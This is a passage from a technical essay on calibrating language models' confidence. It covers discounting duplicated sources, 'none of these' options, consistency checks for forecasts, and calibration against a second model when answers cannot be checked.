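If a system counts copies as independent evidence, correcting the count is more direct than correcting the final probability. The system would group documents by origin, estimate the effective number of independent documents in each group, and then combine the groups. For a group of n documents with correlation r, the effective number is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), as before. Suppose a system finds seven reprints of one agency report, two articles that partly share sources (r = 0.5), and one independent investigation. Together they count as 1 + 1.33 + 1 = 3.33 independent documents. Suppose also that each independent document is right 65 per cent of the time, and that all ten documents support a claim that was initially as likely to be true as false. The claim then has a probability of 89 per cent, compared with 99.8 per cent if the system treats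 all ten documents as independent.

The puzzles and invented news reports described earlier suggest that grouping by origin works if the system knows the origins and can use them, but real web pages often lack information about where their claims came from.

Temperature scaling can't correct confidence reports when the true answer is missing from the options being compared. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that changing the temperature cannot shift probability towards outputs that the model ranks low. Adding an option such as "none of these" at least gives the missing answer a share of the probability. To test whether a system uses this option well, a tester could remove the right answer from a random 20 per cent of multiple-choice questions. The probability of "none of these" should then average 20 per cent across all the questions,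 however much evidence the system has. As evidence increases, that probability should rise on the altered questions and fall on the rest.

Damani and colleagues offer indirect evidence that models assign too little probability to answers they haven't listed. They sampled many answers to each question and added up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total should be at most 1, with the remainder left for answers the model did not give. After training with the confidence reward, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often above 1 on unfamiliar tasks. The invalid answers in the guessing game show the opposite danger, that a badly designed reward gives models too much incentive to avoid a real answer.

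### Questions that nobody can check

All these tests and corrections require known answers, but people also ask AI systems questions whose answers can't be checked soon enough to be useful, such as whether a policy will backfire in 20 years or whether a research plan is sound. It is also unclear which checkable questions these resemble. For example, a question about a rare drug interaction could be grouped with medical questions, questions about rare events or questions on topics with little written about them, and a system may be calibrated on one of these groups but not another. The partial carry-over to new tasks suggests that this concern is justified.

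One reply is that the system's overall record matters even if no single question has an obvious reference class. Liu and colleagues quote the statisticians Nancy Reid and David Cox, who call a procedure unacceptable if its repeated use would "give systematically misleading conclusions". A developer can collect the answers that eventually become known, but the questions they resolve may differ from those that are never resolved.

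Another reply is to check whether the probabilities fit together, which requires no answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten such tests. One requires that

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B).

This is the martingale property again, with B as the next thing to be learned. If a system gives B a probability of 0.4, and gives A a probability of 0.8 if B is true and 0.3 if B is false, it should give A an overall probability of 0.5. If it states 0.6, it has made a mistake, whether or not A and B turn out to be true. Unlike the Martingale Score, this test doesn't require giving the system new evidence.

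Paleka and colleagues compared the results with the accuracy of forecasts for events that had since resolved. For some tests, such as those on conditional probabilities, inconsistency correlated with the Brier score at more than 0.9 across forecasters. Other tests did little to predict accuracy. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the same rule, using hidden circumstances that the models had to infer from context. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between models, and persistent incoherence on a question was a sign that the answer was wrong.

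Failing a consistency test can reveal a problem with forecasts, but adjusting them to pass may not fix it. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to pass certain consistency tests, the forecasts did no better on other tests and were no more accurate. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that models gave logically easier questions a lower confidence than harder ones 31 per cent of the time, and that common ways of reducing calibration error did not change this inconsistency.

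A second model can also be used to adjust probabilities when the answers are unknown. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, give the example of a forecaster who states 10 per cent for half of a set of investments and 70 per cent for the rest, an average of 40 per cent. A cruder forecaster, known to be calibrated, always states 50 per cent. The smallest change that brings the first forecaster's average up to 50 per cent raises the two figures to 20 and 80 per cent. This improves the forecaster's Brier score by 0.01 whichever investments succeed, as long as half of them do. In experiments with three families of 8-billion-parameter models, they used the pretrained version of each model to correct the version trained to follow instructions, and reduced calibration error by more than 40 per cent on common benchmarks. On questions whose answers can't be checked,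 though, we have to assume that the second model is calibrated.

Consistency tests alone could miss one of the main causes of growing overconfidence, which is treating dependent evidence as independent. An analyst who makes this mistake can still apply Bayes' rule correctly, but to a wrong likelihood, so the probabilities stay consistent with each other even as the overconfidence grows.

Even when nobody can check the analyst's conclusion, checking their predictions about the evidence can still reveal the mistake. Someone who believes that reports are independent and right 65 per cent of the time should never give more than a 65 per cent probability to the next report agreeing with the earlier ones. On that assumption, the probability that the next 20 all agree is at most 1 in 5,500, so if they do, the assumption is almost certainly wrong. A system could predict each document's contents before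 opening it, and a tester could score those predictions. The test works less well if nobody knows how reliable the sources are, because 20 copies of one mistake look the same as 20 accurate reports. To tell them apart, someone has to find out where the reports came from.
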